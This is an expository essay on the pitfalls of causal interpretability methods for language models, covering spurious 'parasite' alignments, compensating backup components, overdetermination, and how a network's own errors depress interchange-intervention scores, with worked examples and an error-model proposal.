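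In the second test, the researchers trained the same kind of map to make a carry change the answer by a number other than 10. They tried every number from 1 to 9, and the swaps gave the intended result at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so a search that finds one this easily would probably have found a carry worth 10 whether or not Llama uses it. I think this is the strongest evidence of the three.

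The third test was a plot of the whole plane, which was possible because the map reduces the question to two coordinates. For each point, the researchers took a random addition problem, moved its state there and recorded how much the answer changed. They also marked where the states of ordinary problems lie.

If the carry were genuine, problems with a carry would lie in the region that produces answers with a carry, and the rest would lie in the other region. The researchers made the same plot for a variable that Pythia-1B does appear to use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the prompts lay in the expected regions. In the plot for addition, problems with and without a carry were neatly separated along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change. The answer went up or down by 10 only when the state moved along the other diagonal.

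### How a map joins two unrelated directions

Sutter and colleagues call this kind of variable a parasite feature. The map reads a property of the input along one direction (the discriminative direction) and uses it to push the state along another (the steering direction), which changes the output. The network itself does not connect the two directions.

They explain the idea with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. After "The man next to the counter" the verb would be "is", and after "The woman next to the counter" it would be "are". Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections cannot change the behaviour of a language model that handles English verbs correctly.

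Let $g$ be the value of this neuron, −0.1 for "man" and 0.1 for "woman". Let $n$ be the state's position along the direction that controls the verb, where positive values give "are" and negative values give "is". Both subjects are singular, so suppose $n = -0.5$ for each. A swap along a single direction changes $n$ most when that direction is halfway between the two axes. The change is then half the difference in $g$, or 0.1, which raises $n$ only to −0.4, so the verb is still "is".

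A general linear map can describe the state as $(g,\ n-5g)$. The base "man" is then (−0.1, 0) and the source "woman" is (0.1, −1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (0.1, 0), which translates back to $g = 0.1$ and $n = 0.5$. The model then outputs "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts, because the factor of 5 turns a small difference in gender into a large change in the verb.

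Such a map exists whenever three conditions hold. There must be a discriminative direction, along which the two classes of input lie more than a distance $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ on either side of zero. There must also be a steering direction, along which the output is settled one way above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ and the other way below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$. The last condition is that the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread within each:

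$$2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} > \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\,\big(\delta_{\text{steer}}+\varepsilon_{\text{max}}\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction. Along the steering direction, $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest distance between an ordinary state and zero, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and a threshold.

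To see where the inequality comes from, suppose the map moves the state by $\lambda$ along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. Swapping inputs of the same class moves the state by at most $\lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, which must be less than $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ so that the output doesn't change. Swapping inputs of different classes moves it by more than $2\lambda\,\delta_{\text{disc}}$, which must be at least $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}+\delta_{\text{steer}}$ to move any state past the far threshold. A suitable $\lambda$ exists exactly when the inequality holds. The two directions may be unrelated and at right angles.

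Rotations cannot amplify, so to find parasites they need classes that are much further apart ($\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\text{max}}+\delta_{\text{steer}}$) and a limit on the spread within each class. This makes parasites less likely but doesn't rule them out. In tests of the absurd hypothesis on real models, the richer map beat rotations in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, but the two did about equally well in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers mention parasites found by rotations as one possible explanation.

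Testing on new words does not reliably expose a parasite either. In another experiment, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to control this judgement through the topic, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, swapping the topic made the intended judgement 37 times more probable relative to the other, on average. The map generalised because the model distinguishes food from entertainment and has a direction that controls its judgement.

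### The dispute over interpretability illusions

An earlier dispute concerned a narrower version of the same problem. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines two directions. The first distinguishes the inputs but lies in the network's null space, meaning it has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant on ordinary inputs but changes the output if an intervention activates it. They considered such results unfaithful to the network because they depend on the null space.

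Wu, who had led the Alpaca study, replied with several colleagues that using the null space is not in itself a fault. Suppose a network stores a variable along the direction (1, 1), and the next layer reads only the second number. A swap along (1, 1) is then the right intervention, even though the change to the first number has no effect on what follows. Geiger was an author of both the critique and the reply, so the two sides overlapped.

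Parasite features can produce a false result without relying on the null space. The network may use the discriminative direction elsewhere, as a model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues say the result is false because the map connects two things that the network keeps separate. They regard Makelov's illusions as a special case.

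The weak point is that they have no formal definition of "causally unrelated". They think it is enough that either the two properties have nothing to do with each other in the data or the two directions do not interact inside the network. English grammar shows that gender and verb number are unrelated. No similar argument works for the carry, because whether the units digits add up to more than 9 does affect the tens digit. The case against the carry variable therefore depends on the three tests described above.

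Another proposal is to reject interventions that put the network into unnatural states. Grant and colleagues (2025) call these states divergent representations and separate harmless ones, which differ only in ways that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that the network does not normally use. A ban on unnatural states would block the proof of the 2025 theorem, because the proof translates every new combination of serial numbers into a state that no input produces. But valid swaps also mix parts of two inputs and often create a state that neither could produce alone, so a strict ban would exclude many of them too. The ban might also miss parasites, because the altered state can resemble one that the network reaches from other inputs.

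### What the failed search for a carry shows now

The search with the richer map probably did not find a carry variable that Llama uses, so it does not overturn the original failure. It also does not confirm that Llama has no carry variable. Sutter and colleagues say that the model could still represent the carry nonlinearly.

In the new experiments, the state at layer 20 clearly separates problems with a carry from those without along one direction, so a probe could read the carry there. But nobody has found evidence that later layers use this direction to set the tens digit. Llama might add by combining angles, as the trigonometric account proposes, which would explain the lack of evidence. It might also use a carry at an earlier token, which these searches would have missed because they looked only at the last one.

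The original search may have failed because Llama stores the carry linearly but in a direction that is not orthogonal to those of other variables, so rotations could not isolate it. This explanation is harder to test than it first appeared. The richer map could in principle have found such an encoding, but training can settle on any map that raises agreement, and a parasite raises it just as well. The search returned only one map, so a genuine carry could exist alongside the parasite and not appear in the results.

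## Components whose effect is hidden by backups

The test that removed the supposed carry subspace from Llama was inconclusive because other components might have made up for the loss. Any search based on interventions has the same weakness, since it assumes that changing a real cause changes the output.

### Two components that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. When X is 1, removing a component means setting it to 0.

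| Intervention when X = 1 | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two components both cause an outcome and each would be enough without the other, someone who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call an outcome with several such causes overdetermined.

Interchange interventions have the same problem. Suppose the algorithm being tested has one variable, equal to X, and outputs its value. If X is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, swapping A gives A = 0 and leaves B = 1. The algorithm's output would be 0, but the network's output stays at 1 because of B. If X is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, swapping A changes the output to 1, as predicted. The outputs also match when X is the same in the base and source, so IIA over all four combinations is 0.75.

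If a network's output depends only on two copies, A and B, of a true-or-false variable, the copies can't completely hide each other's effect. Swapping a 1 into A when both copies are 0 gives the state A = 1, B = 0, and the algorithm predicts an output of 1. Swapping a 0 into B when both copies are 1 gives the same state, but the algorithm predicts 0. The network's output for that state must match one of these predictions, so one of the two swaps succeeds. But three copies with a majority vote can hide the variable. No single swap changes the output, so IIA is 0.50, the same as for a part that the network never uses.

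The location of the copies also matters. DAS swaps a subspace of the activations at one layer and token, so one subspace can hold both copies if both are there. The search can fail if a copy is at another token, or if a later layer recomputes the value from information the swap didn't change. Such recomputation may have happened in the Othello network, where a probe read the original colour again one layer after an edit.

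### Missed causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces two problems in interpretability to the counterfactual theory of causation. David Hume wrote in 1748 that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. David Lewis made this precise in 1973 by defining an event E as causally dependent on C if E would have occurred given C and would not have occurred without it. Intervention experiments test for this dependence, but Lewis considered it sufficient for causation, not necessary, and allowed causes to act through a chain of intermediate events.

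A search can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same effect. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither, yet it is odd to say that neither rock broke the bottle. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the empty air where the bottle had been. Billy's rock is a backup that would have broken the bottle only if someone had stopped Suzy's.

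Mueller classifies the backup components found in language models as preemption. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar roles usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect.

The second problem is that dependence need not carry along a chain. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. With 1 for yes and 0 for no,

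$$\text{ducks}=\text{boulder},\qquad \text{lives}=1-\text{boulder}\,(1-\text{ducks})$$

Changing "boulder" and letting the rest follow always gives "lives" = 1. Setting "ducks" to 0 while the boulder is rolling gives 0.

Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit explains how the model continues a numbered list, and includes a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number. Nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, because the method kept only parts that affected the final output. Mueller then measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain in which layer 0 detects particular numbers, layer 1 detects sequences of numbers, and layer 2 detects increasing sequences.

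If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A when all of A's influence on C passes through B and A can set B to any of its values. Mueller expects these conditions to be rare in neural networks, where a neuron is one of many influences on the next layer and has many routes to the output.

A search that scores only final answers can go wrong in two ways. If the proposed algorithm omits the route that cancels a variable's effect, it predicts a change in the answer that doesn't occur, and the search fails. Including that route makes the algorithm predict no change, so even a part of the network that does nothing will match the prediction.

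### How much language models compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared how much the layer had directly contributed to the score of the model's top answer with how much that score fell.

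The score usually fell by less than the removed contribution. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain this compensation.

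In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mostly in later layers.

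The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model barely compensated, and sometimes it compensated so much that its prediction improved. Part of the compensation came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the internal state. Removing a head tends to shrink the state, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. By a rough estimate, this amplification offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

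Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is usually incomplete, because an important head still has a visible effect. This is less reassuring when the measure is IIA, which registers only whether the answer changes. Suppose a swap should move the correct answer's lead over its rival from +2 to −2, but the rest of the network offsets 60% of the change. The lead falls to +0.4, so the answer stays the same and the swap counts as a failure, even though it removed most of the lead. Reporting the change in scores alongside IIA would show this effect.

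### Copies and counterweights

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John hands a drink to, and the model should answer "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier work had identified eight backup heads. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

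Some of the eight heads may not be backups. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the four that behave most like name movers and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Other heads behaved more like backups. The effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that compensation comes from a backup switching on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the signal for its answer. They then weakened and reversed this signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, but the responses of later components changed roughly linearly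 with the signal. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these, which the paper calls counterweights, pushed against the signal even in the undamaged model.

The difference between a counterweight and a second copy matters for interchange interventions. Suppose a component contributes +1 to an answer and a counterweight subtracts 70% of whatever the component contributes, leaving 0.3. Removing the component lowers the total by only 0.3, which looks like 70% repair. If a swap changes the component's contribution to −1, the counterweight adds 0.7 and the total becomes −0.3, so the answer flips, as the algorithm predicts. A second copy would have kept contributing the old value. If most self-repair comes from counterweights, it interferes with swap-based searches less than the removal experiments suggest.

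Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some further support in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just written, even when no component has been removed. Still, Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, and cancellation cannot explain a head that starts doing a missing head's job.

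Compensation may also shrink as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled enough heads in each of six Pythia models to remove 0.5 from the right name's lead. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, but about 0.38 of the loss remained in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had been suppressing the right name much more strongly, so it could compensate more by easing that suppression. Compensation has limits in any case. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that masking 20 of the heads that fetch information from the context cut a model's accuracy from 100% to zero.

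### Intervening on several components at once

The obvious remedy is to change several components together. In the example with A and B, removing either one alone has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 1. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction, and no experiment on a single component can measure it.

There are too many sets of components to test them all. Each of $n$ components can be in a set or out of it, which gives $2^n$ sets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2\times10^{43}$ sets in total. As with the search for circuits, no known shortcut works in every case.

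Researchers can detect some redundancy with less computation by restoring components as well as removing them. They run the model on an altered input, put back one component's original value and check whether the original answer returns. In the two-copy network, setting A back to 1 while B stays at 0 restores the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal misses parts of a mechanism when any one of them suffices, and that restoration misses parts when all of them are needed.

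Whether a researcher disrupts a component or restores it makes a large difference in GPT-2 small. For the strongest name mover head, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.29 when they disrupted it in a normal run and 2.58 when they restored it in a disrupted run. The head ranked twelfth of 144 by disruption and first by restoration. Interchange interventions on pairs in both directions already combine the two tests, which is why the two-copy network scored 0.75 instead of 0.50. Neither test finds anything in the network with three copies and a majority vote, because a researcher has to change two copies at once to change the output.

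Gong and colleagues propose testing each remaining component of a network both with the known part of a mechanism in place and with it removed. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of components. Given one of the eight documented backups and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the method can't be used when a search has found no part of the mechanism to remove, as can happen if every copy hides the others.

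For DAS, a joint intervention means learning rotations at several sites and swapping the resulting subspaces together. This has the same problem as swapping the whole state, because the more a swap replaces, the less we can learn about the algorithm from its success.

Single-component interventions are sometimes enough. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) measured the effect of a name mover in GPT-2 small before and after changing an earlier head that feeds into it. When they held the name mover's own output fixed, its effect typically changed by only 2.62%. The single-component measurement was accurate in this case, but they needed a joint experiment to show that.

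### Does a component with no effect belong to the mechanism?

One could reply that a component whose removal changes nothing isn't part of the mechanism, so a search that omits it is correct. On this view, an explanation should include what makes a difference, and a shorter one is better. Rushing and Nanda also warn that removing components puts a model into states it was never trained to handle, so some apparent backups may be side effects of the experiment.

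In cases of overdetermination, this reply wrongly implies that neither A nor B is part of the mechanism, so nothing inside the network produces the answer, even though removing both destroys it. We could keep just one of them, but a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both behave correctly, so a preference for smaller circuits gives no reason to choose one over the other. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that an intervention without effect doesn't show that a component played no causal role. Mueller adds that networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, so a rule that excludes redundant causes would distort our overall picture of how networks work.

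The reply is more convincing for a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that, as long as the rest of the model is intact, such a component can match an irrelevant one in activity, gradient and the effect of removing it. The backup contributes nothing to the answer on those inputs, so I think an account of how the model reached that answer can fairly leave it out. It still belongs in an account of what the model would do under intervention, which is what causal abstraction describes.

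A component can also be dormant on one set of prompts and active on another. Rushing and Nanda report that on general text, GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names without anyone disabling the name movers.

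## When the network performs the task imperfectly

A search can also score badly because the network makes mistakes and the algorithm doesn't. Nearly all the algorithms in these studies are idealised, meaning they give the correct answer to every input. Alpaca answered 15% of the price questions wrongly, so an idealised algorithm can't match it completely, even if Alpaca uses that algorithm most of the time.

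### Why a perfect score requires a perfect network

The set of all pairs of base and source includes the pairs in which both are the same input. In those pairs, the swap overwrites part of the state with the value it already has, so the network gives its ordinary answer. The algorithm gives its ordinary answer too. If IIA is 1, all these pairs must agree:

$$N(b)=A(b)\quad\text{for every input } b$$

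Here $N(b)$ and $A(b)$ are the answers the network and the algorithm give without any intervention. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA restricted to these pairs equals ordinary input-output accuracy. An idealised algorithm is always right, so a single wrong answer from the network rules out an IIA of 1.

The choice of alignment map makes no difference, because any invertible map translates an unchanged description back into the same state. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues therefore has to assume that the network solves the task, even though it allows any map.

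The proof doesn't tell us how far below 1 the score must fall. With $n$ inputs there are $n^2$ pairs, and only $n$ of them pair an input with itself. If the network gets a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs wrong, the proof guarantees only that

$$\mathrm{IIA}\le 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

In the version of hierarchical equality with 81 inputs, one wrong answer guarantees only one failure among 6,561 pairs, so IIA could still be as high as 0.9998. A random sample of pairs would probably miss that failure. The proof therefore does not contradict the near-perfect scores that nonlinear maps reached on untrained Pythia models, which could not do the task.

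### A correct hypothesis that scores 0.852

Usually a correct hypothesis loses much more than the proof requires. Suppose a network has to report a yes-or-no variable. It computes the variable, stores it in one part of its state, and later reads that part to produce the answer. On 10% of inputs it computes the variable wrongly. On 6% of inputs, something in the rest of the state makes it misread the stored value. If the two faults occur independently, the answer is right when neither occurs, and also when both do, because two reversals cancel:

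$$0.9\times0.94+0.1\times0.06=0.852$$

Now a researcher swaps exactly the part that stores the variable. The stored value comes from the source, where it is wrong 10% of the time, and the network reads it in the base, where it misreads the value 6% of the time. The algorithm predicts the source's true value, so the same calculation gives an IIA of 0.852. The researcher has the right algorithm, site and map, but would report a failure if the threshold were 0.90.

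The problem gets worse as the network becomes less accurate. With fault rates of 30% and 25%, accuracy and IIA are both 0.60, while guessing gives 0.50.

### Why accuracy is not a ceiling

Accuracy and IIA were equal in this example only because the faults were independent. IIA combines a stored value from one input with a reading from another, so it depends only on how common each fault is. Accuracy also depends on how often both faults occur on the same input.

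| Where the two faults occur | Task accuracy | IIA with the right map |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Never on the same input | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| Misreadings only where the stored value is wrong | 0.960 | 0.852 |

In the second row, IIA is above the network's accuracy. In the third, IIA is more than 0.10 below the network's accuracy, because most of the network's faults cancel each other out on ordinary inputs, but the swaps separate them so that they no longer cancel.

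The excess in the second row is only 0.012, so this effect alone probably doesn't explain why the "left boundary" algorithm reached 0.90 in the Alpaca study when task accuracy was 0.85. Sampling error, at about 0.01, is also too small.

One possible cause, which Wu and colleagues suggested, is that swaps repair some of the model's errors. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) tested a language model on choosing the right verb form in sentences with relative clauses. For sentences the model had got wrong, the experimenters changed a small subspace of its 768-dimensional state so that the model would correctly treat the verb as outside the clause. This corrected up to 30% of the errors.

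Training the rotation is another possible cause. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared directions learned by DAS with swaps of the whole state, which involve no learning. It compared them at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state reproduces the network's own answer to the source. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as DAS pushes the output further towards the predicted answer, even beyond what the network would do itself.

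A stronger intervention can correct the network's error. Suppose the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one is −4.0 on the base input and −0.5 on the source input, so the network gets the source wrong. Swapping in the whole state from the source raises the difference by 3.5, to −0.5, and the answer is still wrong. An intervention along a learned direction that raises the difference by twice as much brings it to +3.0, which makes the answer right.

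Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 cases, each a task in one model, in which the learned direction moved the output further than the whole state did. In 555 of these cases, the learned direction was also significantly more accurate than the network, and in 13 it was significantly less accurate. The median accuracy for each model was 0.96 to 1.00 with the learned direction and 0.93 to 0.97 for the network. When they trained DAS to match the size of the network's own effect instead, the medians fell to 0.86 to 0.94, so the excess came largely from the training objective. Their tasks differ from the price task, and nobody has run this comparison on Alpaca, but the "left boundary" rotation had the same kind of training.

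Accuracy is still a useful rough guide to what IIA to expect. On questions with one fixed price range, Alpaca's accuracy was about 0.94, and the best IIA for "left boundary" was also 0.94. With irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, accuracy was 0.84 and the two-variable algorithm's IIA was 0.83.

### Alpaca's right and wrong answers

Wu and colleagues expected IIA to be higher on questions that Alpaca answers correctly and much lower on the others, and they tested this with the two-variable algorithm. The last column of the table shows how closely the pattern of scores across layers and token positions resembled that of the main experiment.

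| Questions tested | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Only those answered correctly | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only those answered wrongly | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The figure of 0.71 is far above the task accuracy of zero, and the correlation remains high. The paper suggests that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions and may be "narrowly missing" the correct answers.

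The comparison with zero is misleading on a task with two answers. Suppose the correct answer to the base question is yes, Alpaca answers no, and the swap should change the answer to no. If the swap has no effect, Alpaca still answers no, which counts as a success. On wrongly answered questions, a swap with no effect therefore succeeds whenever the algorithm predicts a change. The floor of about 0.50 in the main experiment implies that the algorithm predicts a change in roughly half the pairs, so a swap with no effect should score about 0.50 here too.

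Other baselines are even closer to 0.71. Wu and colleagues report that always giving the most frequent answer would score about 0.66, and their searches on the untrained LLaMA model reached 0.69. They give no baselines for the wrongly answered questions alone, where the mix of yes and no may differ. The 0.71 is also the highest of many scores, so it is more likely to exceed a baseline by luck.

We also shouldn't expect a correct hypothesis to score well on these questions. In the network with two independent faults, the right map scores 0.61 when the network gets every base wrong and the sources are random. When the network gets both base and source wrong, the map scores only 0.46, worse than an idle swap. A score on wrong answers alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the hypothesis is correct.

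The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence. If Alpaca handled these questions completely differently, there would be little reason for the same layers and positions to stand out. But a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so it supports the claim that the same places matter, not that the mechanism works equally well there. Neither figure shows that Alpaca narrowly misses the right answer. IIA is based only on final answers, so testing this would require the probabilities Alpaca gives to yes and no.

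### Why correct inputs do not score 1.0

Removing the questions Alpaca answered incorrectly raised the best IIA from 0.86 to 0.88. If Alpaca's mistakes were the only reason for the shortfall, and this step removed them all, the score should have risen to about 1.0. The remaining gap of 0.12 has several possible explanations.

In the network with two faults, keeping only the bases that the network answers correctly raises the score only from 0.852 to 0.894, because some sources still supply wrong values. Keeping only the pairs in which it answers both the base and the source correctly raises the score to 0.986. A study of this kind therefore needs to filter both inputs.

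Some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a network works out 70% of yes-or-no questions properly and guesses the rest. It gets 85% right, but about 18% of those right answers are guesses. Filtering for right answers keeps these guesses, although the algorithm does not describe how the network reached them.

A swap can also fail when the network answers every input correctly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two neurons that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

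$$h_1=0.45\,p+0.05\,q,\qquad h_2=0.05\,p+0.50\,q$$

The network answers true when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 when p and q are both true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are right. Suppose the base is "p false, q true", the source is "p true, q false", and we copy the first neuron, which stands for p. The algorithm predicts true, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network answers false. The swap creates a state that no input can produce, and the network's margin is too small to keep the answer correct there. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 0.8125 even though the network has perfect accuracy.

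Finally, the algorithm may describe the network on some inputs but not on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, they looked for the sum of two of the numbers, which a step-by-step method would compute first. The sums of all three pairs had intermediate scores, and the sum of the first two numbers scored highest. Task errors can't explain these scores because the network made no errors. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

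Li and colleagues, whose method sorts inputs into groups, found similar results after discarding every wrong answer. In one test, a network computed "(A and B) or C" with 99.7% accuracy, but a search for the final answer at an early site scored only about 0.78. The site appeared to track only C, which equals the final answer whenever "A and B" is false. In another test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to find an item in a list of ten groups. The hypothesis was that it uses the group's position. The model answered over 98% of questions correctly, but only 24% of input pairs gave the predicted result in both directions. The hypothesis worked mainly for groups near the start or end of the list.

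### Dividing the score by accuracy

One common remedy is to treat the network's accuracy as the best possible score. Wu and colleagues coloured their maps of Alpaca in this way. The scaled score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-\text{floor}}{\text{accuracy}-\text{floor}}$$

so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means as good as the network's own accuracy. They mention two possible floors, the score of a random rotation and the score of always giving the most frequent answer. The table applies both to their best scores, using 0.66 as the second floor for all four algorithms.

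| Algorithm | Best IIA | Scaled from random rotation | Scaled from most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Scaling makes it easier to compare networks of different ability, and it shows that a raw score of 0.86 is high for Alpaca. But the mid-point algorithm's score nearly halves when we change the floor, and two scores are above 1, so accuracy is not a real maximum. Scaling can also make a correct hypothesis look poor. When most of the two-fault network's faults cancel, its accuracy is 0.96, and the right map has a scaled score of only 0.77 with a floor of 0.50.

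A scaled score of 1 also hides the algorithm's failure to predict any of the network's errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure for image classifiers called error consistency, which is how much two classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, after subtracting the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. An algorithm that is always right will agree with Alpaca on 85% of ordinary questions, because Alpaca is right on 85% of them. That is the agreement expected by chance, so the algorithm's error consistency with Alpaca is zero. Only an algorithm that sometimes predicts a wrong answer can score higher.

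### Discarding the inputs that the network gets wrong

The other remedy is to test only inputs that the network answers correctly. Li and colleagues do this first, to separate failures of the interpretation from ordinary failures at the task. It worked well in their logic test, where they had to discard only 0.3% of the inputs. Errors at the task could not explain the score of 0.78 on the remaining inputs.

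Filtering is less reliable when a network makes many mistakes. It selects inputs by whether the network answers correctly, so it keeps lucky guesses and pairs of faults that cancel. It also narrows the claim, because a hypothesis that scores 0.95 on the 60% of inputs the network gets right is an account of those inputs only. Pîslar and colleagues describe a related trade-off between the number of inputs a hypothesis explains and its IIA. Researchers therefore need to report the share of inputs they kept along with a filtered score.

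The wrong answers that were discarded are also evidence. In GPT-J, for example, the pattern of wrong sums was evidence against the idea that failed carries caused them. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that error consistency cannot be computed when the two systems being compared are always right, because there are no errors to compare.

It is often better to restrict the task by a rule that doesn't depend on the network's individual answers, as Wu and colleagues did when they limited the distance between the price bounds. This narrows their claim, but anyone can tell from a question alone whether the claim covers it, and the remaining questions include both Alpaca's successes and its failures.

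When a search fails, the most useful check is to compare the scores before and after filtering. A large rise would suggest that the network's mistakes had hidden a good match, while a score that stays low needs another explanation. Wu and colleagues reported this comparison only for the two-variable algorithm, which had already succeeded, so we don't know how much Alpaca's mistakes contributed to the low scores of the midpoint and bracket algorithms.

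## What a model of the network's own errors requires

Scaling the score and discarding wrong answers both leave the network's mistakes unexplained. The alternative is an error model, a high-level algorithm that uses stated variables to predict the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Because an error model doesn't have to solve the task correctly, the network's mistakes no longer rule out an IIA of 1.

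Psychologists have built models of this kind for children. In 1978, Brown and Burton described BUGGY, a program that diagnoses mistakes in subtraction. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) report that the group used BUGGY and its successor to analyse the work of thousands of students. Nearly all the systematic errors came from procedures that differed slightly from the correct one, which the researchers called bugs. For example, a child who leaves a zero unchanged when borrowing from it will answer 305 − 118 with 197 instead of 187, and 402 − 135 with 277 instead of 267.

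Someone who says that a child has a bug is predicting which problems the child will get wrong and the exact digits of each wrong answer. Brown and VanLehn accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test. They called unsystematic errors slips, meaning that the child did something unintended.

An error model of a neural network has to meet four requirements:

1. It gives the network's actual answers, including the wrong ones.
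2. It produces them through variables and rules, not through a list of exceptions.
3. It predicts the results of interventions on inputs that the network gets wrong.
4. It holds for errors that the researcher did not use to build it.

Researchers can test the third requirement on networks, which was impossible in the work on bugs in children's arithmetic because nobody can swap a carry or a borrow inside a child's head.

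### A network that drops some carries

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly, except that it drops the carry when the units digits add up to 10 or 11. It answers 27 + 64 with 81 instead of 91. With random digits, 17% of problems meet this condition, so the network's accuracy is 83%.

A list of exceptions could contain the entry "27 + 64 gives 81", but this entry would not predict the network's answer to 47 + 34. The units digits in that sum also add up to 11, and a model that contains the condition predicts the network's answer, 71.

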